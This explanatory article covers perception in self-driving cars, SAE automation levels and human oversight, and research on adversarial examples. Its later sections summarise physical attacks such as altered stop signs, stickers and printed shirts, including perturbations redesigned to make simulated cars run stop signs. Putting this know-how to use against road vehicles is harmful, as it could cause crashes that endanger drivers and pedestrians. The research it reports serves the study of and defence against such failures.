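# Small input changes, machine perception and human oversight in self-driving cars

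## How a self-driving car perceives the road and who oversees it

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car using data from cameras and other sensors. The part of the software called perception uses this data to identify objects, lanes and signs and to estimate distances. In current cars, perception consists largely of neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on large collections of examples instead of writing rule by rule. A change in the scene that a person would miss or think harmless, such as a patch of glare or a sticker on a sign, can cause perception errors. Most self-driving cars therefore have an overseer, a person expected to notice or correct the car's errors. The overseer may be the driver, a paid safety driver in a test vehicle, or a worker in a distant control room.

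Suppose a driver is on a suburban road on a clear afternoon, with the car controlling its own speed. Low sun is shining off a 30 km/h sign on the right. The driver reads the sign easily and sees nothing unusual about it, but the camera behind the windscreen records a bright streak across the first digit, and the software reads 50. The car is following a slow van and matching its speed, so the driver can't detect the error from the car's motion. Then the van turns off and the car speeds up.

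The scene is invented, but carmakers warn their customers about most of what happens in it. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of its owner's manual, says that reflected sunlight, glare and shadow can make a sign hard to recognise. It also says that the car may show the wrong limit or fail to control its speed properly, and that the driver is still responsible for keeping to the limit. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* has a similar list, and warns that the display may show a limit above or below the real one, or a sign that does not exist. Some cars pass the reading on to adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. Auto Express reported that an implausible reading can make those cars brake or accelerate harshly.

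### From a camera frame to the brakes

A camera sends the software a series of still frames, many per second. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels is about 6.2 million numbers, and the software receives nothing else from the camera. Most automated cars also carry other sensors. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which lidar measures distance with laser light, radar measures range and speed even in bad weather, and the software combines the sources so that one can make up for the weakness of another. Lidar and radar are little help in reading the number painted on a sign, so the car relies on its camera and perhaps a map for that.

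In the traditional modular design, the frame goes first to a perception network, which draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and adds a label such as "van" or "speed limit 50". Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only the box and the label. In the example, the later stages receive "50" but no information about the streak of sunlight that produced it.

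Tracking then links the boxes in each frame to those in earlier frames, so that the software can treat them as one van and work out its speed. Many trackers also ignore an object that appears in only one frame, which filters out brief mistakes. This filtering doesn't help when sunlight stays on the sign for the whole approach and causes the same misreading in frame after frame. The survey *To New Beginnings* (2025) describes detection, tracking and prediction as separate submodules in Autoware and Apollo, two widely used driving platforms.

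The remaining steps turn a description of the scene into movement. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a prediction module forecasts where surrounding road users will go over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If the van slows, the tracker lowers its estimate of the van's speed, the prediction module forecasts that the van will be closer to the car, the planner chooses a slower path, and the control layer applies the brakes. The planner treats the speed limit as a maximum, so a limit of 50 has no effect while the van holds the car to 30.

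Each module uses the output of the one before it with little checking. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small mistake in perception that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

### What the network learns, and what its confidence means

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer of a sign classifier produces one score for each label its designers provided. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the scores are too. Engineers run the network on images that people have labelled, measure how far the scores fall from the correct labels, and use an algorithm to shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over a very large number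 of images.

Training produces a set of weights that gave mostly right answers on the training images. Nobody specified that the shape of a numeral matters and the shine on the metal does not. If a texture or tint happened to accompany a label in those images, the network's answers may depend on it as much as on the numeral. Engineers cannot detect this by inspecting the weights, because there are commonly millions of them and no single one represents "3" or "sign".

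The scores usually reach the rest of the car as confidence scores between 0 and 1. A common way to get them is the softmax function, which turns the raw score z of each label i into a share of the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the sunlit sign gets raw scores of 4 for "50", 2 for "30" and 1 for "80". Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidence scores are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The software reports a limit of 50 with 84% confidence.

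That figure measures how far the label "50" outweighs the other labels under the network's current weights. Such readings may not be correct 84 times out of 100. Engineers call the match between confidence and accuracy calibration, and they can check it only by counting right and wrong answers on labelled images. A good count on clean signs is weak evidence about signs in glare. The shares must also add up to one, so a classifier with no label for "unreadable" will divide its full confidence among the speed limits it has labels for, whatever is in the image.

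Designers set a threshold for the scores, and the software discards any detection below it. A low threshold may make the car brake for things that are not there, while a high one may make it miss real objects. A threshold does not filter out a wrong detection with a high score, and later modules cannot distinguish it from a correct one. A person can also cause such an error deliberately by altering the input, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

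### End-to-end driving models

Some systems merge these steps into one trained model that turns sensor data into a planned path or a steering command. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, from 1989. It passed a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarse laser range image through a single hidden layer of 29 units to produce a steering direction, without a separate stage to find the road first. Many later systems learn by imitation, where training adjusts the weights to bring the model's output as close as possible to what a human driver did in the same situation. Others learn by reinforcement, where the model tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training favours those that earn a reward, for instance for making progress without a collision.

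In a modular design, a team can improve its detector's test score without improving the driving, because detection metrics may have little to do with what the planner needs, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. Training all the stages together is attractive because it uses errors in the final path to correct the weights at every earlier stage.

The same survey uses "end-to-end" for systems whose parts are trained together to produce the final driving behaviour, and many of these keep a recognisable internal structure. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes systems with and without such structure. One model maps an image, the car's own measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. Others also learn side tasks such as object detection or depth estimation, which makes them easier to interpret.

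Perception errors are easier to trace in a modular car, where an engineer can open the log and find the speed limit the system read, such as "50". A model that goes straight from image to action may have no such entry, leaving the engineer to work from the fact that the car went too fast. Side tasks, such as listing detected objects, restore part of the record, but such a list does not prove that the steering depended on it.

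### Who has to notice

The term "self-driving" covers systems that require very different things of people. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that engineers and regulators commonly use, lists the term as deprecated. It instead sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several. The level reflects the role a person is designed to have, not what the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under SAE's definitions.

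Every automated feature below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its designers meant it to work. These can include types of road, areas, weather, times of day and speeds. SAE International describes, for instance, a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather with good lane markings. ODDs are fairly coarse, and few would mention the angle of the sun on one sign, so the misreading in the example could happen with the car well inside its domain.

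At **Level 2**, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and supervises. People often call this driver assistance, but SAE uses that term for Level 1, where the system handles either steering or speed. The driver must notice every error, including errors the system doesn't signal, using the view through the windscreen, the feel of the car and the dashboard display.

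The display can help a driver supervise the system, but it can also show the wrong information. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) describes a Tesla whose screen showed that the system had recognised roadside 30 km/h signs, yet often gave the limit as 50. A driver who compares the screen with the road can catch the error, but one who relies on the screen gets the wrong limit from the system they are meant to supervise. The Flemish transport ministry's spokesman said that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

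A display can also warn that the system is performing poorly, but only if the system detects the problem. NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance fails to detect when poor visibility degrades its performance, and whether it alerts drivers in time to respond.

At **Level 3** and above, the standard calls the system an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while active. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat no longer has to watch the road, but must be ready to take over when the ADS issues a request to intervene. SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without watching the alarm. After the request, the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds.

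The ADS monitors its own performance and issues the request when it detects that something has failed or that the car is about to leave its ODD. The user should also respond to evident breakdowns, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car sideways. If the ADS misreads a sign with high confidence, it issues no request and the user feels no physical cue. This is a silent failure, an error that the system neither detects nor reports. A person who is looking at a phone won't notice it until the car does something odd.

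At **Level 4**, the ADS drives and handles its own failures within its ODD. The people on board are passengers and don't have to monitor anything. Robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are Level 4. While a company is testing such a car, it may put a safety driver behind the wheel. Much like a Level 2 driver, the safety driver watches the road, judges the car's behaviour and takes over if it goes wrong.

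Once the safety driver is gone, people oversee the car from a distance. A remote driver steers and brakes the car in real time, while a remote assistant only gives information or advice and the ADS keeps driving. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026), a Norwegian news report, describes distant control rooms where each worker oversees many cars at once.

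In the bag example, the car sent a request for help because it had stopped. SAE defines remote assistance as a response to a situation the ADS cannot manage, so nothing prompts a request when a car drives on with a wrong reading. A remote worker who does look in sees the road through the car's cameras. If glare has washed out a sign in the image, the worker sees the same washed-out sign, though a person may still make out the 3.

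The last resort at all these levels is the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 2 the driver brings the car to this condition, and at Level 3 the person who takes over does so if they judge it necessary. A Level 4 system must be able to reach it alone, perhaps by pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in its lane. A failure, an approaching exit from the ODD or a user's request prompts the system to stop, but reading a sign as "Speed limit 50" with 84% confidence does not.

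Whether the sunlit sign leads to harm depends on whether the software misreads it, whether the error changes the car's motion, and whether anyone notices in time. While the van was in front, the software had the wrong limit but the car still drove as it should have. A driver who glanced at the dashboard then could have noticed the 50 before the car sped up, but one who learns of the error only from the acceleration has much less time to react, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second.

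## What counts as a small change, and to whom

"Small" can mean several things when we say that a small change caused a large error in the example of the sunlit sign. Evidence about one kind of smallness often does not apply to another.

Researchers call any change to the input of a perception system a perturbation, whether it is deliberate or caused by weather, wear or a fault. A perturbation is numerically small if the pixel values barely change. It is imperceptible if a person cannot tell the changed image from the original, even when looking for a difference. It is inconspicuous if a person can see it but has no reason to think it matters, like the sun on the sign. It is visible but unwatched if anyone who looked would know at once that something was wrong, but nobody is looking, as when a stop sign lies in the grass while the person in the driver's seat reads a message.

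A computer can calculate the numerical size of a change from the two images alone. Other measures of its size require experiments with people, and the results depend on how long people look and what they are looking for. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people online to choose between two answers to questions about images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 66.9% of the time when they glimpsed the image for 80 milliseconds and saw the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Seeing the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points with unlimited time, but by only 1.8 points with a glimpse.

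Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, drew similar distinctions for deliberate changes. They distinguished between changes that nobody could detect, changes that leave the content recognisable, and inputs that merely look unsuspicious. They looked for a real product or system that an attacker could harm only with an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a car to misread a sign does not need an invisible change, because passers-by ignore stickers and scratches.

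### A limit on every pixel

Most research on adversarial examples has nevertheless used the numerical meaning, because a computer can check it. Write x for the list of pixel values in the original image and x′ for the list in the changed one. The perturbation is norm-bounded, with bound ε, if

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers as a single number. The one used here, the max norm, is the largest change to any one value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of ε = 8 lets every value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Other norms add up the squares of the changes or count the changed pixels. Mathematical proofs of robustness usually assume a limit of this kind too.

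Whether people can see a change within the bound depends partly on what they can compare it with. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) describes a test in which 36 people looked at 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the altered version on the right. They rated the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for ε up to 8 and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32.

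People are much worse at spotting changes without the original. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images into altered and clean, knowing that some had been changed. They flagged 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. The two studies used different images and different kinds of change, so their numbers can't be compared exactly. Still, a driver is in the position of the second group, with no clean copy of a sign to compare it with. A change that people would spot side by side is still perceptible, even if few of them notice it on its own.

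A second experiment in the same paper shows that changes with the same ε can differ widely in visibility. The researchers showed ten people 40 images, each altered by one of four methods at an ε of 16, and asked them to pick the 20 that seemed most altered. People picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from each of two others. Large changes can also pass as natural. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people called images with large, natural-looking changes realistic 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for images with numerically small changes.

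### Stickers, shadows, paint, glare and a shaking camera

The definition works poorly on real roads. A sticker that covers 2% of a sign can change those pixels by 200 steps or more, so the change is huge in the max norm but small in a norm that counts changed pixels. A driver sees the sticker but finds it unremarkable, which is why researchers have used stickers in experiments with altered signs.

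A shadow that halves the recorded brightness lowers a pixel value of 200 to 100, a change more than twelve times as large as ε = 8 allows. People rarely mistake a shaded sign for a different sign, and most would not remember that it was in shade.

Worn lane paint raises a different difficulty, because the definition compares two images and there is no photograph of the line when it was new, taken from the same spot in the same light. A researcher could draw a fresh line into the image and measure the difference, but the size of the perturbation would then depend on how the line was drawn.

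A streak of glare can push pixel values to 255 and wipe out what the camera would have recorded there. The driver, who sits in a slightly different place from the camera, may not see the streak at all. In that case it hardly makes sense to ask whether a person would notice the perturbation, since it exists only in the camera's image.

The last case comes from Gilmer and colleagues. If a whole image shifts sideways by one pixel, a person will barely notice, if at all. But along the edge of a black numeral on a white sign, pixels that were close to 0 become close to 255, so the max norm of the change is nearly as large as it can be. A camera on a moving car shakes enough to cause such shifts constantly.

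So a network could give the right answer for every change within ε = 8 and still fail in all five cases. Gilmer and colleagues list other situations that designers must handle anyway, including stop signs that blow over, junctions where the sign is missing and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. They doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists imperceptible changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

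Norm-bounded perturbations also matter because a network that gives different labels to two images a person cannot tell apart must be relying on something people do not use. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to work out what that is.

### The linear account

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a "hardly perceptible" change could make an image network give the wrong label. The same change could mislead a second network trained on different images, so the cause could not be specific to one set of weights. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), they proposed that the space of possible images contains pockets of error that ordinary images almost never fall into. Later work found that adversarial examples fill dense regions and are not isolated points,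 which undermined this explanation.

In a well-known example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then confidently labelled it a gibbon after the researchers altered it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the alteration is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

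The argument starts with a model much simpler than a neural network, in which a label's score is a single weighted sum of the pixel values. If each value x_i, with weight w_i, changes by η_i, the score moves by

Σ_i w_i η_i

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, so that one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, and suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing one value by one step moves the score by about 0.00004, which is nothing. But if every value changes by one step, and every change pushes the score the same way, the total is

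150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of values, and with weights of equal size it is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Both perturbations have the same ε, and a person would see neither. In the sunlit-sign example, the label "80" had a raw score of 1 and a confidence of 4%. Adding 5.9 to that score would raise the confidence to about 94%, while adding 0.015 would leave it at 4%. Darkening every pixel value by 20 steps would be visible, but if positive and negative weights were mixed at random, it would typically move this simple model's score by only about 0.3, much less than the invisible change that adds 5.9.

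This arithmetic is why resistance to random noise is poor evidence of resistance to anything else. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added. It misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise, which was no real improvement on the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

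The linear account may also explain why one altered image misleads several networks. Networks that learn the same task may end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one network's weights will partly line up with another's. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that this explanation did not account for all the errors.

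Deep networks, however, are not linear. The simple function between layers often keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no sum crosses zero, the whole network behaves like one weighted sum. When one does, the network behaves like a different weighted sum. The space of images therefore splits into many regions, each with its own linear formula, and the argument above works only if the original image and the altered one are in the same region, or at least in regions with similar formulas.

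In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its altered version and computed exactly where the network switched from one linear formula to another. The line crossed many of these linear regions, more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The slope along the way differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average, so a calculation based on the starting slope is badly off. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer regions along such lines. They were therefore more linear than ordinary networks, which counts against the theory that linearity causes adversarial examples.

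Their networks were small, built for digits and thumbnail photographs, and the result may be less stark in a large network. The sum of 5.9 is best taken as a demonstration that many tiny effects can add up, not as a prediction of how far a real sign detector's score would move. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) had already offered a rival explanation based on the angle of the boundary between two labels. If the boundary leans close to the natural images, a small change to an image is enough to move it across.

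### Patterns that predict the label

Neither of these geometric accounts explains what the network is responding to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it often responds to real information. They define a feature f as any number computed from the image x. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero after the worst perturbation within the bound. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

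The researchers' main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image with that label. To a person, the new collection looked full of mistakes, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. They then trained new networks only on this collection and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

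When the wrong labels were random, the new networks got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every category had one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than chance, but the new networks scored 43.7%. Only the slight alterations connected the training images to the right answers, so the alterations must have carried patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help identify what is in them.

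A sign classifier could also come to rely on a faint pattern of this kind. The pattern may work well for years and then change with a new camera or a new type of sign coating, even though the sign looks the same to people.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they mention some that another researcher built without such predictive patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns should be called useful features at all. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that different networks produced for one image and found shapes that people could easily recognise. Some of what misleads a network may therefore be a faint version of something a person would use if it were stronger.

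### Elephant skin on a cat

Other researchers have compared people and networks on images where the difference is easy to see. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In each trial, a person saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers gave instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture, and told participants that there was no right answer. Across the paper's nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials.

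When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks in the comparison ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The researchers then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs redone in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. Because its design was the same, the result suggests that much of the texture preference came from the training images. The retrained network also handled almost every distortion tested better than the original did, except blur.

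A test with cats and elephants cannot show what a particular car's sign detector relies on, but it does have some relevance to cars. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, lists ResNet-50 among the general-purpose networks in the perception software of autonomous systems. Rain, rust and dirt alter a sign's surface long before they alter its outline, so a person who recognizes signs by their outline would have little reason to expect these changes to cause trouble.

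Elsayed and colleagues tested whether images altered to mislead networks would also mislead people. They stress that the definition of an adversarial example does not require it to be imperceptible, and their own changes were visible, at ε = 32. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped version disturbed the image by the same amount but changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks used for testing.

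People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the clean ones or the flipped controls, although the difference from the controls was borderline for pictures of spiders and snakes. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the label favoured by the alteration more often than chance would predict, so the alteration did more than degrade the image. With unlimited time, people generally identified the images correctly.

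Drivers normally look at a sign for much longer than 71 milliseconds, so the experiment gives no reason to think they would make the same errors. It does suggest that early human vision has something in common with these networks, and that people correct themselves when they keep looking. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, found another similarity. They asked people to work out which label a machine had given to an altered image, and in one experiment 87% of participants did better than chance. However, guessing a machine's mistake when asked is very different from making that mistake, and drivers have no reason to guess how a machine would label a sign.

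### Newer models

Most of those networks are now old, and accuracy has improved greatly since. Accuracy does not settle whether people and machines go wrong on the same images, so researchers measure that separately, as error consistency. Let p_o be the share of images on which a person and a model are either both right or both wrong, and p_e the share one would expect by chance from their accuracies. Then

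κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 1 means that a model and people fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured κ on distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes that people had seen for 200 milliseconds. The most human-like model available to the researchers had a κ of 0.28. It followed shape over texture in 60% of cases, compared with 22.1% for the older ResNet-50 and about 96% for people.

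Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of images. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. With a κ of 0.28, that figure would be 77%, and the person would be right on about 58% of the images the model gets wrong.

Blurring the images before the model processed them raised κ to 0.37, halving the remaining gap to the level of agreement between two people. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to the human eye and brain filtering out fine detail, especially when an image appears only briefly. A network given unblurred images has access to detail that people in the experiment could not use. This plausibly causes some of the errors that follow from changes people cannot see, but the experiment did not test adversarial examples. The researchers also note that models now outperform people on some distortions.

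The results for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, are mixed. Kang and colleagues tested 20 of them on the same questions they had put to people. Thirteen scored higher than people who only glimpsed the image, and six scored higher than people who knew the question and took their time. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people in the second group missed. Many of these questions involved small details in large pictures, which people may have been unable to make out on the screen. The models also missed questions that most of this group got right, as many as 353 for one model.

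Models look worse on tests built around what people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 questions that people answer easily. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) finds that vision-language models do not judge the slant of a surface from its texture the way people do. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause and attributes 53% to visual perception. The most common fault was missing a decisive visual cue. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

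That last figure seems inconsistent with the results of *HumanVQA*, where strong models rarely failed on the same questions. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were answered wrongly by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since *HumanVQA* drew its questions at random from existing tests, while *Humanity's Sixth Sense* looked only at failures on tasks meant to probe intuitive perception.

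*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared descriptions of scenes by people and by models. For recent models only one type of error remained significant, and it suggests that they sometimes rely on different parts of the image than people do. The gap between models and people has narrowed, by some measures a great deal, but not closed. None of these studies tested the perception software of a production car, which has to process many frames a second and may be much smaller than the models compared.

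### Illusions

A fair objection is that people misperceive things too. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares adversarial examples with visual illusions and notes that both help researchers learn which features of an image a system relies on. Drivers overlook motorcycles and misjudge speed in fog. If a car made fewer mistakes than its driver, it would seem odd to fault it for a few strange ones.

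For supervision, it matters whether the person and the car make mistakes on different inputs. Elsayed and colleagues observe that human illusions generally do not look like slightly altered photographs of ordinary things, and *Can you hear me now?* (2020) calls adversarial errors the most striking reported difference between human and machine recognition. Drivers know from experience that fog is difficult, and they slow down for it. But that experience gives them no reason to expect the car to have trouble with a clean-looking sign in good light.

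A human overseer is also useful because people and models make different mistakes. A driver can correct a car that reads a 30 sign as 50 only if the driver doesn't misread it too. In the 80% example, raising κ from 0.28 to 0.37 would lower the share of the model's errors that a person could correct from about 58% to about 50%. More human-like perception would make the car's mistakes easier to anticipate, but the driver would be able to catch fewer of them.

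## When a perception error changes what the car does

An error in one camera frame often has no effect on how a car drives. A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), with a camera that takes 20 frames a second, captures about 75 frames over the last 50 metres. If the detector misses the sign in one of them, the output for that frame is wrong. If it misses the sign so often that the tracker drops it, the list of tracked objects is wrong too. The planner may then plan no stop, and the car makes a wrong manoeuvre by driving over the line. A collision also requires other conditions, such as a cyclist crossing at that moment and a driver who does not brake in time.

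Experiments measure different points in this chain, so their percentages are easy to confuse. When researchers report a 70% success rate for an altered sign, they usually mean that a network missed or misread the sign in 70% of frames. The share of cars that would run the sign could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on which frames the network got wrong and how the rest of the car responded.

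### How tracking absorbs an error or preserves it

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes trackers with two settings, H and R. A tracker starts following an object once the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and drops it once the detector has missed it in R frames in a row. Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, Autoware uses 3 and 5, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40.

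Suppose a perturbation makes the detector miss a stop sign in 60% of frames, at random. The chance that it misses six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For 40 frames in a row, it is about one in 750 million. If the detector misses 90% of frames, the two figures rise to 53% and 1.5%. The real odds are somewhat higher because such a run can start at several points during a long approach. Even so, a tracker that drops a sign only after many consecutive misses can tolerate many random errors.

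When errors have a lasting cause, such as glare or a sticker, the misses can be consecutive rather than randomly spread. A 60% miss rate over 75 frames could then mean 45 missed frames in a row, enough to make even the tracker with a limit of 40 drop the sign.

A tracker that is slow to drop lost objects also keeps false detections for longer. With H = 4 and R = 40, if the detector reports a shadow as a pedestrian for a fifth of a second, the tracker keeps that pedestrian on its list for two seconds after the detector stops reporting it. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time and may brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

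### Altered stop signs in 2017 and 2018

The first experiments with real signs did not use a tracker. Opinion about these experiments changed quickly. In July 2017 Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth published *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, and by December three of the four had published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues altered the surface of a stop sign and reported a success rate of about 63.5% against a detector outdoors, from up to 30 feet away. Wang and colleagues later repeated that test and got 61.0%.

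These studies showed that a deliberate perturbation could still cause errors after printing, in daylight and from a different viewing angle, but they did not show how a car would respond. Some of the early work tested only a classifier, which names the sign in a picture it is given, whereas a car must first find the sign in a street scene. The distances were also short. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so one that misses the sign only within 30 feet (about 9 metres) should already be stopping. In many experiments the camera moved straight towards the sign, although real signs stand at the side of the road.

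### The same signs in a whole driving system

Wang and colleagues found no earlier study of sign-hiding perturbations that had included the rest of the driving system, so they ran one. They printed altered stop signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed the approach with a phone, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They ran four detectors on the video and recorded how often each one found the sign at each distance. Then, in simulation, they had a car drive up to a stop sign and randomly deleted its detections to match the rates they had measured. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system.

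The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph for each of five pairings of detector and altered sign. It never crossed the stop line, even though the altered signs had success rates of up to 71.2% against the detectors tested alone. The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car had to brake. One detector, for instance, still found its altered sign in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

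The 71.2% miss rate is also less impressive than it looks. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and the detector, YOLOv2, could not find even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away.

| Distance to the sign | Frames in which YOLOv2 found the clean sign | Frames in which it found the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
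| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The same calculation would give a clean sign a "success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The researchers then redesigned the perturbations to account for the whole car. The simulated car now ran the sign in 10% to 100% of trials, depending on the detector and the speed, with an average of about 70%. This average excludes speeds at which the car failed even with a clean sign.

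The original result of zero also depended on the simulated car's settings. In another test at 35 mph with gentle braking, one of the older perturbations made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, both figures fell to zero, because a car that can stop in a shorter distance has more time to detect the sign. Results were worse for pedestrians than for signs. A printed shirt from an earlier study, used unchanged, led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, although the comparison gives no figure for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

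The first result is therefore good evidence that detector scores should not be read as crash rates, but it does little to show that tracking makes a car safe. However, the redesigned perturbations required full knowledge of the detector, which an outsider would not normally have for a production car.

### Four cars on a parking roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), the same team with one new member, tested cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling US brands and altered stop signs and 25 mph signs using three published methods. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the alterations to fool publicly available networks and tested whether the signs also fooled the cars.

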